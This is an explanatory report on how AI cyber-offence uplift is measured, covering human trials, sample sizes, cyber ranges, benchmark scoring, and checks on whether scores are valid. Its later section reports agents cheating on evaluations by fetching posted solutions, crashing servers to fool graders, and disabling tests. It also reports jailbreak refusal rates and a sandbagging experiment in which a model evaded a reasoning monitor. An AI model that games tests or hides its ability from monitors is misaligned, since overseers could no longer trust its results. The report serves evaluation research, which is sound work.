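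That study's outcome measure combined success, time and partial progress. The researchers awarded points for each part of a program that a participant understood, then divided the points by the time taken. This gets useful information out of a small sample, but a participant who understands half the program in half the time scores the same as one who solves it fully, and an attacker might need the full solution.

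Weaker participants also gained more from AI in NeuroGrid. Across all participants, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but among the top 5 per cent the ratio was only 1.69. Hack The Box reports that the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. The tasks may partly explain the smaller gain at the top, since people who can already solve nearly everything have little room to improve. RAND's harder chains had the opposite problem, as they were too hard for novices to benefit from AI. To find out who gains most from AI, a study needs tasks that suit each group's level.

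Other studies look at defence. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that non-experts got better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, have piloted an experiment on repairing vulnerable software, and plan to run it as a balanced crossover. In a crossover, each participant works both with and without AI, in an order that varies between people. Researchers need fewer participants because they compare each person's results with AI to the same person's results without it. But participants carry what they learn in the first task, possibly from the AI, into the second. The two tasks also have to be about equally hard.

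*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studies low-skilled attackers using a benchmark rather than a trial with human participants. The researchers break eight attack tasks into harmless-looking steps to see whether models will assist. The benchmark can show whether help is available, but it would take a trial to show whether a novice could combine the steps into an attack.

### How many people a trial needs

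Suppose that 10 per cent of people complete a challenge without AI, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 30 per cent. They conventionally accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none. They also want 80 per cent power, meaning that if the rise is real, four out of five such trials would detect it. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

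n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7)]² ÷ (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 62

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent level, 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, and 0.2 is the average of the two completion rates. The trial needs about 124 people in total. A more cautious version of the formula, which allows for people coming in whole numbers, gives about 72 per group. Detecting smaller effects takes many more participants, and a rise from 10 to 20 per cent would require about 199 people per group.

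The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Split into two equal groups, 110 participants would give 55 per group, slightly fewer than the 62 needed in this example. RAND's 157 participants would be enough if both tiers were analyzed together, but not if each were analyzed separately.

With only 15 people per group, a trial would have about a 15 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 10 to 30 per cent, using an exact test suited to small numbers. A typical result might be two completions without AI and five with it. The estimated uplift would match the true 20 points, but the 95 per cent interval would run from about −11 to +47. The researchers couldn't conclude that AI helped, but concluding that it didn't would be a worse mistake because the uplift is real.

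Such a small trial would also exaggerate the 20-point rise if it detected it. With 15 participants per group, the smallest statistically significant gap is 33 points, which means no successes in one group and five in the other.

Small trials are much better at detecting huge effects than modest ones. If AI raised the completion rate from 10 to 50 per cent, a trial with the same 30 people would have about a 54 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If AI raised the rate to 80 per cent, the chance would be about 97 per cent. So if agents have taken novices from near-certain failure to near-certain success, RAND's follow-up, with 15 novices given Claude Code and 15 without it, should be large enough to show it.

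### Whether trials still add information

There is a good case that trials with people are becoming obsolete. They take months, while models change in weeks. RAND published its trial in May 2026 and the follow-up that superseded it in June. Researchers can rerun an agent on every new model, but each new trial needs new people, because earlier participants have seen the answers. Agents also need less and less help from the person using them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network on their own, even though its designers had planted no route in. If an agent can do that, a novice may only have to choose a victim and pay for the agent.

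Researchers can also reuse data from earlier human studies to compare AI models with people, without recruiting new participants. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models the same two reverse-engineering challenges that the 48 people had worked on, and graded them by the same seven-point scheme. They ran each model five times on each challenge. A model counted as matching the best human analysts if the results showed that it was no more than one point worse on average. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 met this standard on both challenges.

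The argument for still studying human participants is that agent runs leave out the person, who can make the result better or worse. A novice may give up at the first refusal, trust a wrong answer or interrupt an agent that was about to succeed. An expert may rescue a stuck agent and achieve something with it that neither could alone. Paskov and colleagues recommend using agents to complement human participants, not to replace them. Their interviewees suggested piloting a study with agents to find badly designed tasks cheaply.

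Trials also leave records that help explain their results. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' conversations with the models from a 2025 biology trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Bad advice had therefore held the novices back, along with their lack of hands-on skill, which completion rates alone couldn't have shown. This matters for prediction because later models can correct bad advice more easily than they can supply practical experience.

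Each answer seems right for some attacks. For a novice attacking an undefended machine, a large trial would now add little, and a small one would be enough to check RAND's inference. Trials remain worthwhile for skilled attackers, for systems with active defenders, and for models with their safeguards switched on, where the person's judgement and persistence still matter. The most useful design would compare people alone, agents alone and people with agents, because without the agent-only group researchers can't tell whether the person contributed anything.

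### Consent, screening and publication

Participants in these trials practise breaking into computers, and some get better at it, so informed consent should cover more than the usual risks of taking part. Participants need to know that they may attack only the test network and that researchers will record their commands and conversations. They should also be able to withdraw without penalty. Researchers should provide the AI accounts, because a developer might mistake participants' requests for a real attack and suspend their personal accounts.

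Screening can show whether participants have the skills the study needs. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR3* (2025) describes an experiment by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, on how skilled attackers behave. Each of the 20 participants spent two eight-hour days in a simulated company network. Across its series of experiments, IARPA collected answers to screening questions, skills-test scores, demographic details, psychological measures and command logs. The experiments didn't measure AI uplift, but an uplift trial would need much of the same information.

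Detailed records create a privacy risk, because in a group of 20 someone might recognise a participant from age, job and test scores even without a name. Screening for bad intentions is hard, because a person who plans to misuse the training can lie. Researchers can limit the harm by using artificial targets and well-known flaws, so that participants learn little that a public course wouldn't teach them.

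Some results are never published. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. Published accounts can also omit basic facts. One interviewee complained that developers' reports on their models often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week.

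Researchers have good reasons to withhold working attack code and the prompts that got past a model's refusals. Publishing group sizes, time limits, confidence intervals and what the control group could use seems to carry little risk, and without these details readers can't tell whether a null result reflects a real lack of uplift or a trial that was too small. Paskov and colleagues suggest tiered access, in which a few vetted readers see the sensitive details and everyone else gets enough to interpret the findings. Researchers can also put a right to publish in their contracts, but a team that depends on a developer for model access may not be able to insist on one.

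## Building and scoring multi-step attack scenarios for AI agents

When the attacker in a test is an AI agent, the testers decide where it starts, what counts as progress, how much computing it may use and how many attempts it gets. Each decision can change the score a great deal, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers chose.

### How testers build a scenario

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent has to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. The Decoder reports that the agent starts without passwords or other credentials. The designers built in a series of weaknesses that leads to the database, and they count 32 steps along this route.

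Thirty-two steps are too many to follow at a glance, so testers also group them into milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, scores each run by how many of nine milestones the agent reached. A run that stops halfway still gives the testers some information.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole route. Human time gives a rough scale of difficulty that doesn't depend on which models exist. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. AISI has timed experts on just over a third of its smaller single-skill tasks and relies on estimates for the rest.

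The computing budget is usually a limit on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Each run of The Last Ones can use up to 100 million tokens. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI found that Anthropic's model was still making progress as it approached the limit, and expected it to get further with more tokens. The score therefore shows how far a model gets with a given number of tokens, which may be well short of the most it can do.

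AISI set a much tighter limit of 2.5 million tokens for its single-skill tasks. It knew this would understate what the models can do, but without the cap they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. A low cap keeps old and new models comparable, though a high one is closer to what a determined attacker would use.

Testers also have to repeat the run, since the same model can behave differently under identical conditions. In one range built at Fudan University, GPT-5.5 attacked a service with a ready-made tool and failed, then on another attempt wrote its own code and succeeded. AISI typically runs each model ten times.

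### The Last Ones, from 16 steps to full completion

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, finishing in 3 of 10 runs and averaging 22 steps.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it completed 2 of 10 runs, while AISI's account from May reports 3 of 10. By then AISI had also tested a later saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview, which completed 6 of 10.

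The latest published results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two government institutes updated in August. By then, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, the best two in 6 and 7 runs out of 10. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it in 1 run out of 10. This result mattered because Moonshot planned to release the model with open weights, which would let anyone download and run it.

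| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | not given | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, August 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

These figures predate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. The range is already becoming less useful for comparing the best models, because an average of 28.5 steps leaves little room for higher scores.

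AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure to complete the range was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs.

In any test that consists of a single chain of steps, an agent that gets stuck on one step is never tested on the later ones, so it scores nothing for skills it may well have. Testers could get around this by starting some runs partway through the chain.

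### Reliability across 32 steps

Long chains are hard even for an agent that is good at every part of them. Suppose that each of the 32 steps succeeds with the same probability r, that the steps don't affect one another, and that one failure ends the run. Then:

P(finishing) = r³²

In a 32-step scenario, an agent that is 95 per cent reliable at each step finishes 19 per cent of its runs (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). At 98 per cent, it finishes 52 per cent. To finish nine runs in ten, it would need to be about 99.7 per cent reliable at each step.

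Small improvements in per-step reliability can therefore look like sudden leaps. Under these assumptions, an agent needs to be about 96.3 per cent reliable on each step to complete 30 per cent of runs, and about 98.4 per cent reliable to complete 60 per cent. A chart of completed runs would show performance doubling, while a chart of per-step reliability would barely change. Both would be accurate, but completed runs matter more to a company whose data the attacker wants.

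Real steps aren't equally difficult or independent. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* (late 2025) found that models were good at choosing the next command but much worse at keeping to a plan, remembering what they had learned about the network, and abandoning dead ends. An agent that loses track at step 5 is likely to do worse at steps 6 to 32. But an agent can often retry a failed step, so r is better understood as the chance of getting past a step before the budget runs out.

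The results from The Last Ones fit the simple formula only loosely. If all steps were equally hard, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, would have finished about 21 per cent of its runs, but it finished none. The first Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and would have finished about 46 per cent, but it finished 30 per cent. We would expect such shortfalls if a few hard steps stopped most runs, but with ten runs per model they could easily be due to chance.

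AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides better evidence of hard steps. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. AISI cautions that the curve alone can't show why. The model may have lacked the skill for that step or been unable to sustain a plan for that long. These explanations suggest different forecasts, since a developer might fix a missing skill without improving long-term planning.

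### What ten runs can establish

The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones twice as often as the first checkpoint did, but ten runs are too few to show that its true completion rate is higher.

If an agent completes 3 of 10 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true completion rate is about 7 to 65 per cent. The limits are set so that an agent with a true rate of 7 per cent would complete three or more of ten runs only about 2.5 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 65 per cent would complete three or fewer equally rarely. For 6 completions in 10, the interval is about 26 to 88 per cent. The intervals overlap between 26 and 65 per cent, so a true rate of 45 per cent, for example, is compatible with both results.

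Overlapping intervals alone can't show whether the two versions differ, so the results need a direct comparison. If the versions were equally good, and 9 of the 20 runs succeeded in total, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test), so these runs don't establish a difference.

The newer version is probably better. It also completed Cooling Tower, which the first one couldn't, and AISI describes its cyber results as stronger overall. But the ten runs don't support the claim that it is twice as good at The Last Ones. A score of zero is uncertain too, because an agent with no completions in ten runs could have a true completion rate of up to about 31 per cent.

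By the formula used for the human trials, AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 60 per cent. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 for Opus 4.6, so 42 runs would cost about $3,600. This is not much for a government institute deciding how dangerous a model is, although newer models may cost more and the institute also needs staff and machines to run the networks. The exercise that led to AISI's July 2026 incident was similar in size to its other tests, with 122 runs across seven models and two ranges, or about nine for each combination.

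AISI's charts also shade the area between a model's worst and best runs. Adding runs either widens this band or leaves it unchanged. The band is easy to mistake for a confidence interval, which gets narrower with more runs.

### AgentCyberRange and the use of hints

AISI does not publish its ranges, but Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University published theirs so that other researchers can repeat the tests. *AgentCyberRange* contains eight networks with 156 machines in total. Of these, 43 are on an intended attack route. The other 113 are decoys or supporting services, included because most machines in a real company are also of no use to an attacker.

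An agent has two hours and 500 actions to take over as many machines as it can. Each time it succeeds, it must leave a marker file in a set place. A separate program checks for the file, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. On some machines the file has to go where only an administrator can write, which shows that the agent gained full control.

GPT-5.5 did best, averaging 31.7 per cent over three attempts. The published percentages fit a total of 41 scored targets, so this average is equivalent to 13 targets and doesn't mean that the model took control of about a third of the 156 machines.

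The team also counted a target as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded, which raised GPT-5.5's score to 43.9 per cent. If every target had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the score would have risen to about 68 per cent. The much smaller rise suggests that the attempts mostly succeeded on the same targets, and that the agent could not solve many of the others within the budget. Rerunning the agent would therefore help an attacker less than the average score implies.

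Liu and colleagues ran the tests at three levels of help, which partly solves the problem of later steps going untested. Giving GPT-5.5 a map of the network raised its average only slightly, to 32.5 per cent. Also telling it which weaknesses to look for raised the average to 46.3 per cent. Finding weaknesses therefore seems to have held it back more than working out the network's layout. The team concluded from records of failed runs that agents wasted effort on machines with nothing to exploit, and often didn't search the machines they had taken over for information that would help them get further.

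Claude Opus 4.7 had the second-best average, 15.0 per cent. Liu and colleagues left out 12 attempts in which the model refused to continue, so a user of the public version would have got less help than the score indicates.

A separate part of the benchmark has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications. GPT-5.5 found 31 of them over three attempts, but only 17 in more than one attempt, so a single attempt would have missed many of them. The agent also found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI. It got no credit for this because the scoring program counts only the flaws on its list.

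### CyScenarioBench

Irregular wanted the scenarios in its *CyScenarioBench* to have more than one route to the goal. Its staff studied real incidents and turned the attackers' decisions into attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. They then built new environments around the trees. Some include simulated employees who differ in how easily an attacker can manipulate them, and monitoring tools that react to what the agent does.

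The benchmark has three levels: a single task, one branch of a tree, and a full campaign with several possible routes. Irregular records whether and how an agent fails, for instance by choosing the wrong branch or acting on incorrect assumptions about the network. Irregular acknowledges that its measurements of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse.

Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training. This also means outsiders can't check the scenarios' quality or difficulty and have to rely on Irregular's description.

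When Irregular first announced its scenario tests, no model had solved any of them. In its latest results, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 27 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Irregular doesn't give the number of attempts per scenario, so readers can't calculate how uncertain these averages are.

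The same report gives some support to Irregular's case for testing whole scenarios. The company's shorter network tasks ask a model to reach one objective among a set of simulated devices. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent on these tasks but only 27 per cent on the scenarios. Astra then more than doubled the scenario score, while the score on avoiding detection rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. A developer who looked only at single tasks would have seen much smaller changes.

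### How SOLVE+ scores a whole scenario

A success rate of 59 per cent means little unless we know how hard the scenarios are. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a draft method, version 0.5, for rating their difficulty before any model attempts them.

Scenario designers divide each scenario into steps and rate each step on five capabilities: finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, gathering information, staying hidden and manipulating people. They rate a sixth capability, planning and coordination, once for the whole scenario. Ratings usually range from 0 to 10 and are defined by human skill. A newcomer to security research could handle anything below 4, an experienced researcher anything below 7 and an expert anything below 9. Written tables describe what each number means, and a colleague reviews the ratings.

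The capability ratings c₁ to c₅ combine into a score for the step:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

Because of the exponentials, the hardest capability largely determines the result. A step that rates 3.0 for writing an exploit and 1.9 for staying hidden scores 3.2. If both ratings are 3.0, the step scores 3.7. Subtracting 4 means capabilities rated zero add nothing, since e⁰ = 1.

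The scores s₁ to sₙ of the n steps then combine in the same way, and planning adds up to two points:

scenario score = ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1)) + planning rating ÷ 5

Irregular's example is a ten-step exercise modelled on a hacking group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scores 3.4, while the whole exercise scores 5.4. Planning is rated 4.2, which adds 0.84 to the total, so the ten steps together must contribute about 4.6. A newcomer could manage any one step, but the whole operation needs someone with experience.

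The score depends partly on how the authors divide the scenario into steps. If they split one step that scores 3.0 into two steps that each score 3.0, the combined score rises to 3.7, although the attack is the same. Irregular advises giving each step one main capability, which limits how authors can divide the scenario but still leaves them some choice.

SOLVE+ may also understate how hard long scenarios are for AI. Thirty-two steps scored at 3.0 each give a total score of about 6.4 before planning is counted, and 64 such steps give about 7.1. For an agent that completes each step 95 per cent of the time, doubling the steps in this way cuts the chance of finishing from 19 to about 4 per cent. Length matters less for people, because they rarely fail an easy step. Irregular chose to measure difficulty for humans because it considers difficulty for models a less established idea.

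Irregular did not include malware development as a separate capability because it sees such work as ordinary programming, which other benchmarks test, combined with skills that the method already covers. But preparing malicious code was the most common bottleneck in Google DeepMind's survey, and a scenario that requires a lot of it could still get a low SOLVE+ score.

Irregular suggests also reading the score as an estimate of uplift. If a model completes a step at expert level, it gives expert-level ability to whoever is using it. The step-by-step profile shows which steps a given person couldn't have done alone. But the model adds little to a step that is hard to do by hand if free software already makes it easy.

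### Partial credit when nobody knows the solution

In the scenarios so far, the designers know at least one way to succeed. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* instead uses real phones, databases and other software with their normal defences and no planted weaknesses, so nobody knows in advance whether a given challenge can be solved. Irregular specifies the system, the goal and the agent's starting position, and the agent chooses how to reach the goal.

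Full success is as easy to confirm as in a capture-the-flag task, because the agent can find a hidden value only by reaching the goal. Partial success is harder to recognise because there is no list of steps to compare the agent's progress with.

Irregular plants markers at points that an agent shouldn't be able to reach. For example, a web browser on a phone has no legitimate way to find out which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if an agent working through the browser mentions that name, it has almost certainly got past one of the phone's protections. The agent gets some credit even if it never reaches the goal, and Irregular has a lead on an unknown flaw to report to the manufacturer.

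Markers detect progress only where the testers placed them. Experts therefore read the run records and give separate credit for useful discoveries that triggered no marker. An AI grader helps them, using examples that experts have already scored as a guide. This review makes partial credit more complete, but also makes it more subjective than judging whether a run fully succeeded.

Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge is because there is no known solution. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* lists factors such as how much of the code the model can see, how many people have already searched it for flaws and how strong the defences are. Irregular uses the predictions to sort the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite.

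Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. With this many challenges, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. If we treat the challenges as independent, the 95 per cent intervals for the solve rates are roughly 32 to 45 per cent for Astra and 11 to 20 per cent for Sol. Some challenges may involve the same systems, which would make the intervals somewhat wider.

The predictions of difficulty did less well.

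| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard ones than on Medium ones. Irregular warns that individual difficulty predictions can be wrong and advises looking at the whole suite, but here the mismatch between predicted difficulty and results appears across whole categories. Perhaps the Hard category happens to contain types of software that models know well. The "Hard" label therefore doesn't yet add much meaning to a result such as 39 per cent of Hard challenges solved. The Elite category does seem to be harder than the rest.

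Real systems also change, and once a manufacturer fixes or publishes a flaw, finding it is a different task. Irregular therefore saves a snapshot of the software versions, goals and scoring rules, and compares models only on the same snapshot at the same time. Otherwise, a model tested in September could beat one tested in June only because someone had published the answer in July.

### What each way of scoring hides

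The five suites differ so much in design that their percentages aren't comparable with one another.

| Suite | What the agent faces | Main score | Latest best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | One office network with a planned route | Steps reached, runs completed | 7 of 10 runs completed |
| Cooling Tower | A network with an industrial control system | Runs completed | 3 of 10 runs completed |
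| AgentCyberRange | Eight networks, mostly decoys | Machines taken over | 31.7% on average |
| CyScenarioBench | Ten private scenarios with several routes | Average success rate | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges on real systems | Challenges solved | 86 of 226 |

**Steps reached** is the most informative score for weaker models, because it distinguishes between agents that never finish. But the average counts easy and hard steps equally and doesn't show how much the runs differ. Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 had similar averages on The Last Ones, 17 and 16 steps, but Kimi K3 completed the scenario once. The first Mythos Preview's average of 22 combines three complete runs with seven that stopped at about step 18 on average.

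**Full completion** is closer to what a victim would care about. But like any test of full autonomy, it gives an agent that fails at the last step the same zero as one that fails at the first.

**Cost per success** includes the cost of failed attempts. If a run costs $85 and three in ten succeed, each success costs about $283. A much weaker model might cost $1.19 per run, which is AISI's estimate for a full run with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. If it succeeded once in a hundred runs (an invented rate), each success would cost $119, less than half as much. Yet a test of ten runs would most likely record no completions, making the model look harmless.

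AISI's ranges have no defenders, whereas a hundred attempts on a real company would probably attract attention. Cost comparisons also depend on which tasks they include. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures leave out the cheaper model's failures on other tasks.

**Time saved against an expert** comes closest to measuring uplift, at least for skilled attackers, but it requires assumptions about the person. Suppose an expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones and has to spend one hour setting up and checking each run of the agent. If three runs in ten succeed, the expert needs 3.3 runs on average and saves nearly 17 hours. If only one in twenty succeeds, setup and checking take 20 hours on average and the agent saves no time. None of the suites measures how long this supervision takes. For a novice,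 who lacks skill rather than time, the completion rate is more useful.

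## Checking what a test score does and does not show

Before relying on a score, an evaluator has to check whether the agent's successes were legitimate and whether its failures came from its own limits or from problems with the test. Most of the evidence is in the run records, which list every command the agent gave and the output it received.

### Cheating

Agents sometimes reach the right answer without doing the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards institute NIST, searched its old records for such cases. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the testers built it, whether or not the model had any idea that it was breaking a rule.

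One problem is solution contamination, in which the agent finds information that reveals the answer but wouldn't be available in the real situation. Cybench reuses puzzles from past hacking competitions, and people have posted solutions to many of them online. CAISI found GPT-5 downloading one of these solutions, searching it for text in the format of a flag, and submitting the result. Agents can also find answers offline, as they did in another case where someone had accidentally left a flag in a configuration file.

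The other kind is grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the automatic scoring program without solving the task. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit published vulnerabilities. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a flaw to trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server random data until the server stopped responding. The scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so it recorded a success.

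| Benchmark | Type of cheating | What agents did | Share of run records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | Searched the web for flags and write-ups | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Solution contamination | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Grader gaming | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

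These shares are lower bounds, because CAISI used an AI tool to search the records and the tool may have missed cases. They are also shares of all runs, including failures. If agents had succeeded in 20 per cent of CVE-Bench runs (an invented figure), cheating in 4.8 per cent of runs would account for almost a quarter of the successes. The shares also combine models that behaved differently. All five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks once each, so its rate was about 1 per cent.

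Failed attempts at cheating were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess at least one Cybench flag, and some did so on most attempts, but none guessed correctly. The low rates in the table may therefore reflect the models' limited ability more than any restraint. The records are from 2025. Only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the most capable models CAISI tested, found Cybench answers online.

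An evaluator can spot cheating by reading the records of successful runs and looking for a flag that was obtained without a working exploit. Evaluators can also set a trap, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym and planted a second, easier flag in the equipment that ran the test. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted flags in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, and it captured the proper flag in 1.3 per cent of runs. OpenAI chose tasks on which cheating would be most tempting, so the 55.4 per cent figure does not show how often Sol cheats in general, but it is a good reason to read the records before believing a Sol success on a very hard task.

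### Broken and misdescribed tasks

An agent can also fail because the task is faulty. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Commission to improve testing methods rather than rank models. In the cybersecurity strand, AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two unnamed open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on the 79 capture-the-flag tasks in the Intercode benchmark. Each model attempted each task ten times.

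One Intercode prompt told the agent to use "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". This mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. On another task, both models failed all ten times. In the records, an agent tried and failed to download a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary web browser. Across Intercode, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's.

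Faults did not necessarily cause 40 per cent of Model F's failures, because an agent that is stuck tries more things and so runs into more missing files and blocked connections. An automated scan flagged failed internet access in almost every one of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few of the easy ones. The missing connection may have made those tasks hard, or agents may have turned to the internet only after running out of ideas. Seah and colleagues say the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, though the faults may have lowered the scores.

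The best way to check that a task can be solved is to have a person or a prepared script complete it from inside the environment the agent will use. If every model fails at the same point, the evaluator should look for a fault in the task before concluding that the models lack the ability.

### Elicitation

When the tasks work, a low score may still reflect poor elicitation, such as a token limit that is too low. Model E reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but when the institutes doubled the limit, they gained almost no extra successes. They also rescored the finished runs under a series of lower limits, counting a run as successful only if it had succeeded within that many tokens. Success rates levelled off before one million tokens.

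In 55 per cent of its attempts, Model E wrote nearly the same reasoning twice in a row. Model F, by contrast, gave up in around 40 per cent of its failed runs. Prompting it to reason more explicitly made it give up somewhat less often but didn't improve its scores.

The token result won't hold for every model. Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress close to AISI's much higher limit, so testers need to find the levelling-off point again for each new generation.

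The institutes also varied the tools and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F hardly changed. (The exercise's list of key findings swaps the two models.) Removing either the Python tool or the system command tool made little difference, because agents ran Python through system commands or system commands through Python, though this used far more tokens. The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings. Model E solved about two-thirds of Intercode attempts and about a tenth of Cybench attempts.

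Uncertainty about the average score across dozens of tasks shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. But the models were erratic on single tasks. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A cyber range with one route to the goal is more like a single task, so five runs would be too few.

Seah and colleagues suggest testing settings on a few tasks for each model, setting the token limit high enough that more tokens would not help, and ensuring agents have the resources each task needs. The exercise included only two open models, so this procedure is more likely to apply to other models than the specific settings are.

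A scoring program can also record a refusal as inability. In an example from biology that OpenAI reports, Astra scored 63 per cent on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The score rose to 90 per cent when OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as a success. OpenAI's expert benchmark of 80 per cent falls between those two scores, and the model's real ability probably does too.

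An evaluator also needs to know whether the cyber classifiers were on, as they would be for ordinary users, or off, as they might be for someone with special access. The charts in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) show results for Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work, so they overstate what the public version would do for most people.

A persistent attacker also faces much weaker protection than a model's refusal rate for single requests suggests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber requests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Sol refused 59 per cent. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who made eight attempts would have about a 51 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI adds further filters, so the actual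 chance may differ.

Finally, a model might hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra had failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it sandbags of its own accord. But OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did.

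### Missing defenders

AISI's ranges have no defenders, which is not unusual. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists this among the ways that ranges can fail to reflect real conditions. An evaluator should find out whether anything in the range reacts to an attack, and whether setting off an alert has any consequence for the agent. If not, some recorded successes may have depended on noisy methods that a well-run company would notice, such as flooding a server with guesses.

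Suppose an agent completes 60 per cent of its runs on an undefended 32-step range. If each step had a 3 per cent chance (an invented figure) of alerting a defender who then stopped the attack, the agent would get through all 32 steps unnoticed about 38 per cent of the time (0.97³² ≈ 0.38), and its completion rate would fall to about 23 per cent.

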